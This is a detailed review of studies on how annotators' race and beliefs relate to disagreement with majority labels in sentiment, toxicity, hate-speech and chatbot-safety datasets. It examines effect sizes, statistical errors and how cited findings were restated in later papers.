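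The groups may also have labelled different posts. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators match the majority label on 95 percent of easy posts and 60 percent of contested ones. A group whose posts are 80 percent easy would average 88 percent agreement, while a group with half of each would average 77.5 percent, even if both groups would judge any given post the same way. This problem affects real comparisons. Arhin and colleagues report that 17.4 percent of Black annotators in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of biased and offensive posts, opposed a final label at least once, compared with 12 percent of white annotators. Someone who labels hundreds of posts has far more chances to oppose a final label than someone who labels five. This is one reason to document how annotators received their posts, as Prabhakaran and colleagues advise.

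Careless work and misunderstandings can also lower agreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes in doing the task from unclear instructions and real differences in values. Mistakes call for better training and quality control, unclear instructions for clearer wording, and differences in values for deliberation. Majority vote treats all three the same way. The categories can also overlap, because clarifying an instruction may require choosing between competing values.

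Software that estimates annotators' reliability can make this confusion worse. The older program MACE assumes that each item has one true label, so a group that consistently dissents can look careless. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, MACE's reliability estimates correlated at 0.58 with annotators' true reliability. Their method, which allows each group its own true label, reached 0.81.

### A comparison that could separate them

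Resampling can show how much of an agreement gap comes from group size. A researcher would need posts that many Black and many non-Black annotators had judged. For each post, the researcher would set one annotator aside, draw panels of five from the rest, half of them with three Black members and half with two, and check how often that annotator agreed with the panel's majority label. The researcher would repeat this for every annotator.

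Setting the annotator aside matters because each person's own vote helps determine the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority label that included that annotator's vote. On the first invented post, with a 7 percent Black share, Black panel members would agree with their own panel's label 63 percent of the time and other members 70 percent. Black people outside the panel would agree with its label 44 percent of the time and others 53 percent. Counting people's own votes therefore raises agreement for both groups and, on this post, narrows the gap between them from 9 points to 7.

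With equal representation, Black outsiders would agree with the label 54 percent of the time and other outsiders 48 percent. The gap reverses because Black annotators are less divided over this invented post (70 to 30) than other annotators (60 to 40). If a gap in real data disappeared under equal representation, group size would probably explain it. If the gap persisted on the same posts, disagreement within the group or careless work would be more plausible.

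Researchers can also compare annotators directly, without constructing a majority label. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided the agreement among members of a group by their agreement with people outside it. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculated it.

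They applied this to judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe, a different task from labelling hate speech. All 104 annotators, including 23 Black and 25 white people, had judged the same 350 conversations, so differences in which items people were assigned could not explain the results. Chance-corrected agreement within the group was 0.193 for Black annotators and 0.145 for white annotators, and the ratios were 1.06 and 0.91. None of these figures was statistically significant, so there was no sign that Black annotators were unusually divided.

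Neither equal panels nor this ratio can distinguish careless answers from sincere disagreement within a group. To tell them apart, researchers could show annotators some posts twice. Someone who answers at random will often contradict an earlier answer, while someone with an unusual but stable opinion will tend to repeat it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend this kind of consistency check to filter out poor work without removing people merely for disagreeing with the majority.

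## Whether majority labels agree less with Black annotators

The finding most often cited for this claim comes from Prabhakaran and colleagues, who measured how closely each annotator's labels matched the majority labels. The average kappa was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This gap is small, and the annotators were judging whether texts were positive or negative, not labelling hate speech.

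### The 2021 comparison

Prabhakaran and colleagues had a hate-speech dataset, the Gab Hate Corpus, with 27,665 posts, but only 18 people had labelled it. The public release gives individual labels without the annotators' backgrounds. Knowing their race wouldn't have helped much, because the researchers excluded any group with fewer than 50 annotators.

The sentiment dataset had 1,481 annotators and recorded their race, gender and politics. They supplied 59,240 labels for 14,071 items, an average of 40 per annotator and about four per item. The majority label was the one that at least half of an item's annotators chose. When four annotators split two-two, both labels meet that threshold, and the researchers don't explain how they settled such ties.

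Average agreement with the majority labels differed significantly among Asian, Black and white annotators in an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain (F(2, 2387) = 3.77, p = 0.02). A follow-up test also showed a significant difference between white and Black annotators (p = 0.03). Agreement didn't differ significantly between men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

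These p-values are not very strong evidence. The researchers ran three such tests, for race, gender and politics. A standard correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the p-value for race is slightly above that.

### Who the annotators were

The dataset comes from *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, in which Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 15 sentiment programs for bias against old age. They collected sentences from a community of older bloggers, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", and swapped "old" for "young". The programs were 66 percent more likely to score the "young" version as positive. The article describes the sentences and the programs but not the 1,481 annotators.

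Their backgrounds appear in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), a study of whether language models' ratings move closer to people's when the prompt describes the annotator. It gives the racial make-up as 76.0 percent white, 13.9 percent Black and 6.4 percent Asian. All were 50 or older, and 48 percent were retired. The table doesn't specify whether these are shares of people or of labels, but the two should be close if everyone labelled about 40 items.

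The gap in agreement appeared in a pool where Black annotators' share already matched the census, so it can't show what happens when their share is lower.

Black annotators were still outnumbered. If they supply 13.9 percent of labels, 55 percent of randomly drawn four-person panels have no Black member and only 1 percent have a Black majority. White annotators could have outvoted them on many items, but Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't test whether being outvoted caused the gap.

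Among political groups, the larger the group, the higher its average kappa. Moderates made up 39 percent and averaged 0.42, conservatives made up 35 percent and averaged 0.40, and liberals made up 26 percent and averaged 0.38. Outvoting would produce this pattern, but the differences weren't significant, and moderates might agree with the majority more often because their opinions lie in the middle.

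Men and women each made up half of the pool, and neither group agreed significantly more with the majority. Yet *Demographic Prompting at Scale* reports that they differed sharply in which words went with which ratings. The correlation between men's and women's word patterns was −0.63, compared with an average of +0.21 between racial groups. If this measure is sound, two groups can read texts quite differently without either agreeing less with the majority, as long as neither outnumbers the other.

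The results for Asian annotators are harder to explain by numbers alone. There were less than half as many Asian annotators as Black annotators, but Prabhakaran and colleagues report a significant racial difference only between white and Black annotators. However, with only about 95 Asian annotators, the test could easily have missed a gap of similar size. Asian annotators may also have judged the texts much as white annotators did, in which case their small number would have done little to lower their agreement with the majority labels.

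Annotators chose from five options ranging from "very negative" to "very positive", which Prabhakaran and colleagues reduced to two. About 43 percent of the answers were "neutral", and the researchers don't specify which of the two categories they put these in. If one group chose "neutral" more often than another, this step could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

### The size of the gap

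The standard deviation of the kappas was 0.26 for white annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators. Dividing the gap by the average of the two gives the effect size:

(0.42 − 0.37) / 0.265 ≈ 0.19

A difference of about 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual conventions. If the kappas in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white annotator has a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55 percent of the time. Race accounts for at most about half a percent of the variation in agreement.

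If half of all labels are positive, chance agreement is 50 percent. The average white annotator's kappa of 0.42 then means matching the majority on 71 percent of sentences, and the average Black annotator's 0.37 means 68.5 percent. If each labeled 40 sentences, the Black annotator would disagree with the majority on about one more sentence than the white annotator.

Many white annotators also disagreed with the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues found very low agreement for around a third of the sentiment annotators, more than 450 people. Only about 206 annotators (13.9 percent) were Black, so most of the people with very low agreement can't have been Black. Assuming a bell curve, about 40 percent of Black annotators and 32 percent of white annotators had a kappa below 0.3.

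The effect size of 0.19 might understate the problem for two reasons. First, a kappa based on 40 items is imprecise, so some of the variation between annotators is noise. Without that noise, the effect size would be around 0.22, which is still small. Second, the average can hide larger differences on some items. If Black and white annotators agreed about nearly everything but disagreed about a particular kind of text, majority vote could regularly go against Black annotators on those texts while the average gap stayed small. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

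### The extra degrees of freedom

The second number in F(2, 2387) should equal the number of annotators minus the number of groups. With three groups, 2,387 implies 2,390 annotators, but the whole dataset had only 1,481. If the researchers counted some people more than once, the test would overstate the evidence for a racial difference.

The other published figures suggest a reporting error instead. The shares in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* imply about 1,125 white, 206 Black and 95 Asian annotators. With groups of that size, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.03 for the white-Black difference, which matches the reported value. With 2,390 people in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.003. This check is approximate because the averages are rounded.

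With these group sizes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, so the true gap could be negligible or nearly twice the reported one.

### How a sentiment finding became a claim about hate speech

Two years later, the result appeared in a different form in *When the Majority is Wrong*, a paper on hate speech. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) wrote that aggregated labels align more with white annotators' opinions "because Black annotators are underrepresented in typical annotation pools". They cited Prabhakaran and colleagues for the whole sentence.

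The new version leaves out that the annotators were labeling sentiment. It also adds a cause that the original analysis did not test and that doesn't fit an annotator pool that was 13.9 percent Black. Prabhakaran and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that aggregation can "sometimes" cause a dataset to under-represent certain groups' perspectives.

The 2021 paper discusses hate speech at length and includes a hate-speech dataset in its analysis of individual annotators, so a reader could easily mistakenly assume that the racial comparison used that dataset too. The 2023 paper's main contribution, a model that predicts how members of a target group would rate a post, doesn't depend on the mistaken sentence or on why the earlier gap arose.

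The phrase "typical annotation pools" is also open to question. Fleisig and colleagues trained their model on a toxicity dataset that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, with 107,620 comments and 17,280 annotators. According to *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, 12.3 percent of the annotators were Black, which is close to the national share. The figure for the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN is also 12.3 percent.

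*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) notes that Kumar's annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Smaller counts of Mechanical Turk workers had found a lower share of Black workers, so Kumar's pool of 17,280 people is a substantial counterexample. It suggests that the share of Black annotators on Mechanical Turk varies between projects, so researchers can't assume it is low in a dataset that doesn't report race.

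The restated claim may still be true, but the 2021 result doesn't establish that it holds for hate speech or that underrepresentation is the reason.

The word "minority" can cause similar confusion. In the title of Muhumuza and colleagues' paper, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, it refers to the annotators who were outvoted on a given post, not to racial minorities. They found that 42.6 percent of the disagreement in HateXplain was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive.

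### Chatbot replies that the majority called safe

Oesterling and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the argument that majority vote suppresses minority perspectives, then look for the effect in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged whether a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations were safe.

The researchers first had a language model mark which features each conversation contained, such as a user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. They then took each demographic group's majority label for each conversation and fitted simple rules to these labels, of the form "unsafe if these features occur together". They did the same for the whole pool of annotators. Finally, they looked for rules they had found for a group but not for the whole pool, and counted the matching conversations that the group's majority had labeled unsafe and the overall majority had labeled safe.

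One such rule separated Millennials from older annotators. It applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

Most demographic groups had their own rules that identified conversations the majority had called safe. A classifier trained on majority labels would not learn to flag these conversations. The rules specific to White annotators, women, Generation Z and people with college degrees captured less of each group's disagreement with the majority. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to these groups being the largest in their categories, which meant the majority labels already reflected their opinions.

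For race, this explanation is doubtful. In the version of the data used for *GRASP*, white people were less than a quarter of the pool, only slightly more than Black people, so they could not have dominated the vote by numbers. A more likely explanation is that their judgements happened to be closer to everyone else's. The agreement ratios in *GRASP* fit this explanation, but the difference is not statistically significant.

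If that is right, majority labels would be closer to white annotators' opinions even if there were as many Black annotators as white annotators, because the other groups would still agree with white annotators more often.

The method's rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, never as safe, so it can't detect cases where the majority objected to something that a group considered harmless. This affects the racial comparison in particular, because in hate speech those cases may be as important as the reverse. In *ModelCitizens*, for example, non-Black annotators rated content about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did.

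The estimates for racial groups were also among the less certain, because splitting the pool by race left few annotators in each group. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply. If this mistake was more common in one group, it could look like a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that race causes the differences they found.

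### Evidence from offensive and hateful posts

In the most direct comparison on abusive text, Arhin and colleagues counted the annotators who had ever disagreed with a final label. A larger share of Black annotators than white annotators had done so, but the difference may partly reflect how many items each annotator labeled.

The Berkeley corpus could support a better test, and researchers have used it to study race in other ways. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* reports nearly identical average hate-speech scores for white annotators and people of colour (0.07 and 0.03, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.3). *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) examines whether Black annotators rate comments containing a racial slur differently from other annotators.

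Comparing average scores doesn't show how often each group agrees with the majority label, because two groups can have the same average while objecting to different posts. If Black annotators marked ten posts as hateful and white annotators marked ten others, their averages would be equal, but the majority label would usually match the larger group's judgment.

Repeating the 2021 calculation on hate speech or toxicity would require no new annotations. Kumar's dataset has roughly 2,100 Black annotators, ten times as many as the sentiment data, and the Berkeley corpus has nearly 800. If kappas varied as much as they did for sentiment, the 95 percent margin of error for the white-Black gap would be about 0.01 in Kumar's data and 0.02 in the Berkeley corpus, compared with 0.04 in the original. The margins would probably be somewhat wider, because each annotator labelled only about 17 posts in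 the Berkeley corpus and, according to Fleisig and colleagues, 20 in Kumar's dataset.

Kumar's data has five ratings per comment on a five-point scale but no official majority label, so one would have to be constructed, as *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* did by vote. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included many comments that were likely to divide annotators. A gap measured on this data could therefore be larger than on ordinary posts, and would mainly describe contested comments.

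The Berkeley corpus must also include at least one post with more than 200 annotators, because Giorgi and colleagues report an average of about 3.5 annotators per post with a standard deviation of 27. If 9 percent of that post's annotators were Black, there would be about 20 of them, enough to compare panels with different numbers of Black members on the same post.

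## How Black and non-Black annotators' ratings differ

Black and non-Black annotators' ratings are very similar when averaged over many posts. They differ more on particular posts. Black annotators object to some posts that non-Black annotators accept, and accept some that non-Black annotators find offensive. Of the datasets behind these findings, only the Berkeley corpus contains judgements of hate speech. The others contain ratings of racial sentiment, toxicity or the safety of a chatbot's replies.

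### Average differences

In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) studied 5,188 tweets about Black Americans. They found the tweets by searching for common hate-speech terms, other keywords and the phrase "black girl magic". Their 291 annotators were Mechanical Turk workers and students at one university. At least five annotators rated each tweet's racial sentiment on a seven-point scale from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive).

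White annotators' ratings averaged 0.071 points higher than those of other annotators, the same gap as if they had rated one tweet in 14 one point higher and the rest the same. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the average annotator rated about 90 tweets, and the researchers describe no adjustment for repeated ratings by the same person. The p-value may therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. A tweet's wording and topic affected its rating far more than the annotator's race did.

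Because the sample was small, Larimore and colleagues also combined Black annotators with everyone else who did not identify solely as non-Hispanic white. This combined group made up 46 percent of the annotators, and its average could hide a larger gap between Black and white annotators. If a third of the group were Black and the rest rated tweets exactly as white annotators did, that gap would be about 0.21 points, which is still small on this scale.

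*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw, 2022) compared how African American and other annotators rated 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. A contractor recruited three pools of US annotators aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five annotators from each pool rated every comment. The control pool could include Asian and Latino annotators as well as white ones.

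Goyal and colleagues reported each difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. The published ratios divide the control pool's odds by the African American pool's. The table also gives the inverse of each ratio, which is easier to read. It also includes the share of comments on which the two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point.

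| Judgement | Control ÷ African American | African American ÷ control | Comments with a gap of a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.986 (not significant) | 1.01 | 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 1.06 | 5.7% |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.94 | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 1.05 | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.714 | 1.40 | 0.5% |

The identity attack, a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, is the closest of these categories to hate speech. If the control pool saw an identity attack in 10 percent of comments, an odds ratio of this size would mean that the African American pool saw one in about 10.5 percent. The relative difference is larger for threats, but threats are rare. If the control pool labeled 1 percent of comments as threats, the African American pool would label about 1.4 percent as threats.

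The smaller differences may not be real. The statistical model has only three degrees of freedom, far too few to include a separate effect for each annotator, so it appears to treat all the ratings as independent. But only a few hundred people supplied the ratings, and a handful of unusually strict annotators could shift a pool's odds by several percent. The test statistic reported for threats, 13.92, also appears to be a copying error, because it is identical to the one for profanity and the confidence interval for threats implies a value of about 240.

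The contractor's selection process might have made the pools more alike. Candidates answered screening questions about toxicity, saw an explanation for each wrong answer, and had to score at least 75 percent. The contractor then chose the highest scorers. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people out of the screening to avoid imposing a correct answer on the cases they wanted to study. Still, the screening favoured people who shared Jigsaw's general idea of toxicity or learned it quickly.

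### How opposite disagreements cancel out

Two comments from Goyal and colleagues' data show how groups with equal averages can still object to different posts.

| Comment | Control annotators who called it toxic | African American annotators who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that a news story failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A sarcastic guess that a man who shot two police officers will be called mentally ill, not a terrorist, because he is white | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
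| Both comments | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Each pool chose "toxic" half the time across the two comments, but the pools disagreed completely about both. If four control annotators and one African American annotator formed a panel and each voted like the rest of their pool, the control annotators would outvote the African American annotator both times, labeling the first comment "not toxic" and the second "toxic".

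The two comments also suggest why the disagreements run in opposite directions. The first is polite on the surface but insinuates something about Black criminals. The second is openly hostile, but it attacks what the writer sees as a double standard favouring white people. Goyal and colleagues did not ask annotators for their reasons, so this is only a plausible reading.

Larimore and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of racial sentiment. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to describe each tweet as a mixture of 12 topics. For seven of the topics, including police brutality, Black history and antiracist politics, the gap between white and non-white annotators' ratings changed with the amount of the topic in a tweet.

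One tweet about police brutality announced a meeting about an incident in which police briefly detained an African American man cleaning outside his home. White annotators gave it an average of 2.0, or moderately positive, and non-white annotators gave it 0.4, close to neutral. Another tweet was by a white person who was trying to fight white supremacy and resented criticism from allies. White annotators gave it an average of 0, and non-white annotators gave it 2. Averaging the two tweets would leave non-white annotators' ratings only 0.2 points higher, although the groups differed by 1.6 points on the first tweet and 2 on the second.

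The researchers deliberately chose extreme examples. For each topic, they took tweets that featured it heavily, kept the 20 on which the two groups disagreed most, and picked the one that best matched their statistical result. The tweet about the meeting is also ambiguous in a way that has little to do with racism. An annotator could rate the meeting, which sounds like an attempt to put things right, or the detention that led to it, so some of the gap might come from different understandings of the question.

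### How much disagreement chance would produce

Goyal and colleagues' pools differed by at least a point in toxicity on 12.4 percent of comments, or about 3,160. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because five people are a small sample of any group. Toxicity ratings ran from −2 (very toxic) through −1 (toxic) and 0 (unsure) to 1 (not toxic). If annotators used only "toxic" and "not toxic", the pools would have to differ by at least three votes out of five to produce a gap that large.

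If African American and control annotators did not differ, and half of each group would call a comment toxic, two panels of five would still differ by three or more votes about 11 percent of the time. If only a fifth of each group would call it toxic, that figure would be about 4 percent. Chance could therefore explain a large part of the 12.4 percent if most comments were divisive, but much less if most were not. Seventy percent of the comments had a Perspective score below 0.6, so many were probably fairly mild.

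Even a complete reversal, with all five members of one panel disagreeing with all five of the other, would happen by chance on about one in 500 evenly contested comments. In a collection of 25,500, a few are likely even if the groups don't differ. The researchers chose the two comments about killings from the 100 with the largest gaps because their themes seemed closely tied to identity. These examples show how averages can mislead, but not how often African American annotators really hold the opposite opinion.

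A reshuffling test would give a better estimate. For each comment, a researcher would pool the ten ratings from the African American and control annotators, split them randomly into two groups of five, and then count how many comments still had a gap of a point or more between the groups. Subtracting this count from the real one would estimate how many of the gaps are associated with race. Goyal and colleagues have published all the individual ratings, so the test needs no new data.

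When the two pools' average ratings were far apart, the control pool more often rated the comment toxic. According to the paper, the control pool's average was on the toxic side of the scale for 7.2 percent of the comments with large gaps, and the African American pool's for 4.5 percent. These are almost certainly percentages of all 25,500 comments, because nearly every comment with a large gap should count as toxic for at least one pool. The scale stops at 1, so when two averages are at least a point apart, the lower one must be zero or less. On this reading, the control pool found about 1,840 of the 3,160 comments with large gaps toxic, and the African American pool about 1,150.

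Goyal and colleagues also found that 71 percent of the comments with large gaps between the pools' averages mentioned an identity, compared with 49.5 percent of those with equal averages. They conclude that annotators from the relevant groups are especially important for such comments. But they had selected two thirds of the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people, so 71 percent is only slightly above the share in the whole collection. Comparing the LGBTQ and control pools gave almost the same figures, 71.0 and 49.4 percent. This could mean that comments about race and sexuality divide people in general, even within the same pool, while comments that everyone calls harmless produce no gap.

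### Hate speech and the race of its target

The Berkeley corpus allows a more specific question, whether annotators respond more strongly to comments that target their own race. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, examined this with a statistical model that separates the hatefulness of a comment from the habits of the person rating it. Each annotator had answered ten questions about a comment, such as how disrespectful, insulting or violent it was. The model describes the choice between one answer and the next lower one as

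log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of answer k, with higher answers meaning more hateful. The comment's hatefulness is θ, and the question's difficulty is δ, which is high for genocide and lower for insults. The annotator's severity, α, is a reluctance to give high ratings, and τ_k allows for answers that people rarely choose.

Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model once to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and once to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people. This gave two values of α for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds. An annotator with a lower α for comments targeting Black people was more likely to give high ratings to them than to equally hateful comments targeting white people.

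The median Black annotator's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as great when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the odds were almost the same (0.97 times as great). If the median Black annotator were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers for a comment about white people, the probability of choosing the higher one would be 59 percent for an equally hateful comment about Black people.

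The difference between the medians was statistically significant (p = 0.00013), but the two groups overlapped widely. Many Black annotators leaned towards comments about white people, and many white annotators leaned towards comments about Black people. Part of this spread is noise, because each annotator rated about six of these comments at most, on average. Most annotators' leans were indistinguishable from zero when tested individually.

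This method compares each annotator's ratings of two kinds of comment, so it does not directly measure whether Black annotators rate a given comment higher than white annotators do. A Black annotator could rate comments about Black people higher than other comments and still be more lenient than most white annotators about both. For a direct comparison, Sachdeva and colleagues looked at one comment that more than 50 people had rated, a crude insult aimed at a Black woman. Black annotators rated it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, but about equally violent. This result is weak evidence about other comments because the researchers chose the comment to illustrate their argument and counted differences as significant at p < 0.1.

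Like Black annotators, white, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators gave significantly higher ratings to comments that targeted their own race, according to a further model covering eight racial categories. Latino annotators did not, although the sample included enough of them to detect a moderate effect. Most differences in how one group rated comments about another were small and not significant.

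This is the opposite of the result in *ModelCitizens*, where non-Black annotators rated content about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. Both results could be true, because content about Black people includes jokes, complaints and friendly remarks as well as attacks. Black annotators may be harsher on the attacks and more lenient about the rest. The studies also differ in method and in what annotators judged, so this explanation needs a test on a single set of posts.

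Giorgi and colleagues compared annotators from many social groups in the same corpus, using its simpler question of whether a post is hate speech (yes, no or maybe). They paired each label by a member of a group with labels that people outside the group gave to the same post. They then calculated two figures. Prevalence is the share of pairs that disagree. Intensity shows which side gives the more hateful label when they do:

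intensity = (pairs where the member's label is higher − pairs where it is lower) / (all pairs that disagree)

If 100 pairs include 80 that agree, 12 in which the group member gives the higher label and eight in which the outsider does, prevalence is 0.20 and intensity is (12 − 8) / 20, also 0.20. If the 20 disagreements were split evenly, intensity would be zero but prevalence would still be 0.20. Giorgi and colleagues found many cases close to this in judgements of hate speech, with low agreement between groups but little tendency for either to give higher labels.

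In 16 of 29 groups, annotators differed significantly from outsiders when labelling posts that targeted their own group. Ten of these groups labelled such posts as hateful more often than outsiders did, and six did so less often. The intensity of the difference was mostly between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, the group member gives the higher label in about 62 percent of disagreements. The largest differences that Giorgi and colleagues describe involve transgender, elderly and Mormon annotators, not Black ones.

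A few posts may have an outsized effect on these results because the published procedure counts every pair of annotators. A post with four annotators, one of them Black, contributes three pairs to the comparison between Black and other annotators, while a post with 200 annotators, 18 of them Black, contributes 3,276. Since the Berkeley corpus has a few posts with very many annotators, ratings of those posts could dominate a whole group's figures. Pairs that share an annotator are also not independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

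### Which words matter to each group

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (May 2026) used the Berkeley corpus to examine whether white annotators and annotators of colour associate different kinds of language with hate. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki represented each comment as a list of numbers derived from its words, so that comments with similar vocabulary had similar numbers. They then tested whether the relationship between vocabulary and hate-speech scores changed with the annotator's race, using only the 44,813 annotations of comments that targeted people of colour.

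The relationship between a text's content and its score was largely the same for both groups. Slurs, calls for killing and comparisons with vermin went with high scores, and praise for artists or reflections on racism went with low ones. Letting the relationship differ by race explained only 1.9 percent of the remaining variation. According to the study, white annotators were somewhat more sensitive to openly violent words and the vocabulary of disease, while people of colour were more sensitive to material that depends on context, including Spanish-language insults within Latino communities. These themes changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with a different set of word representations, so even these small differences are hard to interpret.

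A more basic problem is that the 2026 study's scores seem to be the corpus's estimates of θ, the hatefulness of each comment after adjusting for the severity of its annotators. Sachdeva and colleagues define θ as a property of the comment, so a white and a Black annotator of the same comment would have the same score attached to their records. If the study used these values, any difference between the groups would reflect which comments they received, not how they judged them. The same would apply to its finding of nearly identical average scores for white annotators and people of colour. Analysing the annotators' original answers would avoid the problem.

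All three studies find that racial differences are mostly small, but they use the same corpus, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their evidence on Black annotators comes mainly from Sachdeva and colleagues, because Giorgi and colleagues' summary covers many kinds of group and the 2026 study puts all people of colour in one group.

### Differences by race and gender in chatbot safety

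In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed the DICES chatbot conversations and found no clear shared perspective among Black annotators as a whole. Some differences appeared when they split each racial group by gender.

White men had the clearest shared perspective. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.218 with each other and 0.173 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.26. They rated conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often across the whole dataset. White women agreed less with each other (0.114) than with everyone else (0.152). Combining the two groups gave an unremarkable figure for white annotators as a whole, which hid the difference between men and women.

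Black women agreed with one another (0.213) more than with annotators outside their group (0.188), a ratio of 1.13. This ratio was significant before correcting for multiple tests but not after. The ratio for white men remained significant after the correction, but that group had only nine annotators. There were 16 Black women and seven Black men, too few to estimate how either group would judge new conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite an earlier study of safety ratings by Homan and colleagues (2023), which found little difference by race or gender alone but did find differences between combinations of the two.

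White annotators' agreement with annotators of other races was 0.159, lower than chance would predict, although this result was not significant after correction. Black annotators' agreement with annotators of other races was slightly higher, at 0.181. Oesterling and colleagues found that majority labels in DICES already captured more of white annotators' opinions. These figures make it less likely that this happened because white annotators' judgments were the most similar to everyone else's.

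These results are hard to apply to hate speech. Annotators judged each conversation on 16 kinds of safety problem, including misinformation and political endorsements, and the analysis counted a conversation as unsafe if an annotator found any of them. Two people could therefore call a conversation unsafe for unrelated reasons. The measures of agreement also don't show whether a group was stricter or more lenient than others.

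Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to ratings of offensive social media posts by about 4,300 people in eight world regions. The ratio was 1.31 for North Americans and 1.36 for people in Sub-Saharan Africa, both significant after correction. This dataset is closer to hate speech, but the analysis compares regions rather than races. The results give some reason to doubt that annotators in Kenya or Nigeria could stand in for African Americans, though the study did not compare those groups directly.

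### Posts by Black people and ambiguous posts

Most of this research covers posts about Black people, and much less covers posts by Black people, in which outsiders may mistake ordinary AAE for abuse. Goyal and colleagues hoped that comments mentioning African Americans would include discussions within the community, but they could not separate these from comments by outsiders. Sachdeva and colleagues knew the target of each comment but not the race of its author, and they warn that annotators may misread slurs that members of a group use among themselves. *Annotators with Attitudes*, by contrast, treated AAE posts as a separate category.

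Whether Black annotators rate posts more strictly or more leniently than non-Black annotators can depend on the mix of posts in the dataset. If Black annotators are more sensitive to attacks on Black people but more accepting of African American English (AAE), they would look stricter on a dataset made up mostly of attacks and more lenient on one made up mostly of everyday AAE, even if no annotator's standards changed. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of post could show no average difference by race.

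Posts also differ in how much room they leave for interpretation. Few annotators of any race would find a call for genocide acceptable, so a dataset of such posts would show little disagreement. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment with posts at the opposite extreme, which contain no slurs, threats or direct dehumanisation. Each can pass as a policy concern, a cultural comment or a factual claim. The researchers chose these posts because an annotator's background is most likely to affect how they are read, and they warn that any effect they measure should be treated as an upper bound on the effect for hate speech in general.

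## Race, beliefs and disagreement within groups

Annotators' beliefs about racism predict their ratings of anti-Black posts far better than their race does, and Black annotators often disagree among themselves. Both findings cast doubt on whether race is the right characteristic to balance in an annotation pool. But a trait that barely predicts one person's rating can still shift a group's average rating and thereby change the labels.

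### Race and racist beliefs as predictors

For the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearwords. The workers then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, such as the belief that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, or that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve.

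Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for white workers. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.30, about the same as the gap between women and men. Ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly by race. Only about 83 of the workers (13 percent) were Black, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

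The study reports the effect of race as d but the effect of beliefs as a correlation, r, and the two are on different scales. If p and q are the Black and white shares of the two groups combined, the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq))

For race this gives a correlation of 0.10, which can go beside the others.

| Characteristic of the annotator | Correlation with offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts | Correlation with racism ratings of anti-Black posts |
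|---|---|---|
| Being Black rather than white | 0.10 | not significant |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for freedom of offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Measured by squared correlation, race accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings, and racist beliefs account for 26 percent. With equal numbers of Black and white workers, race would account for about 2 percent.

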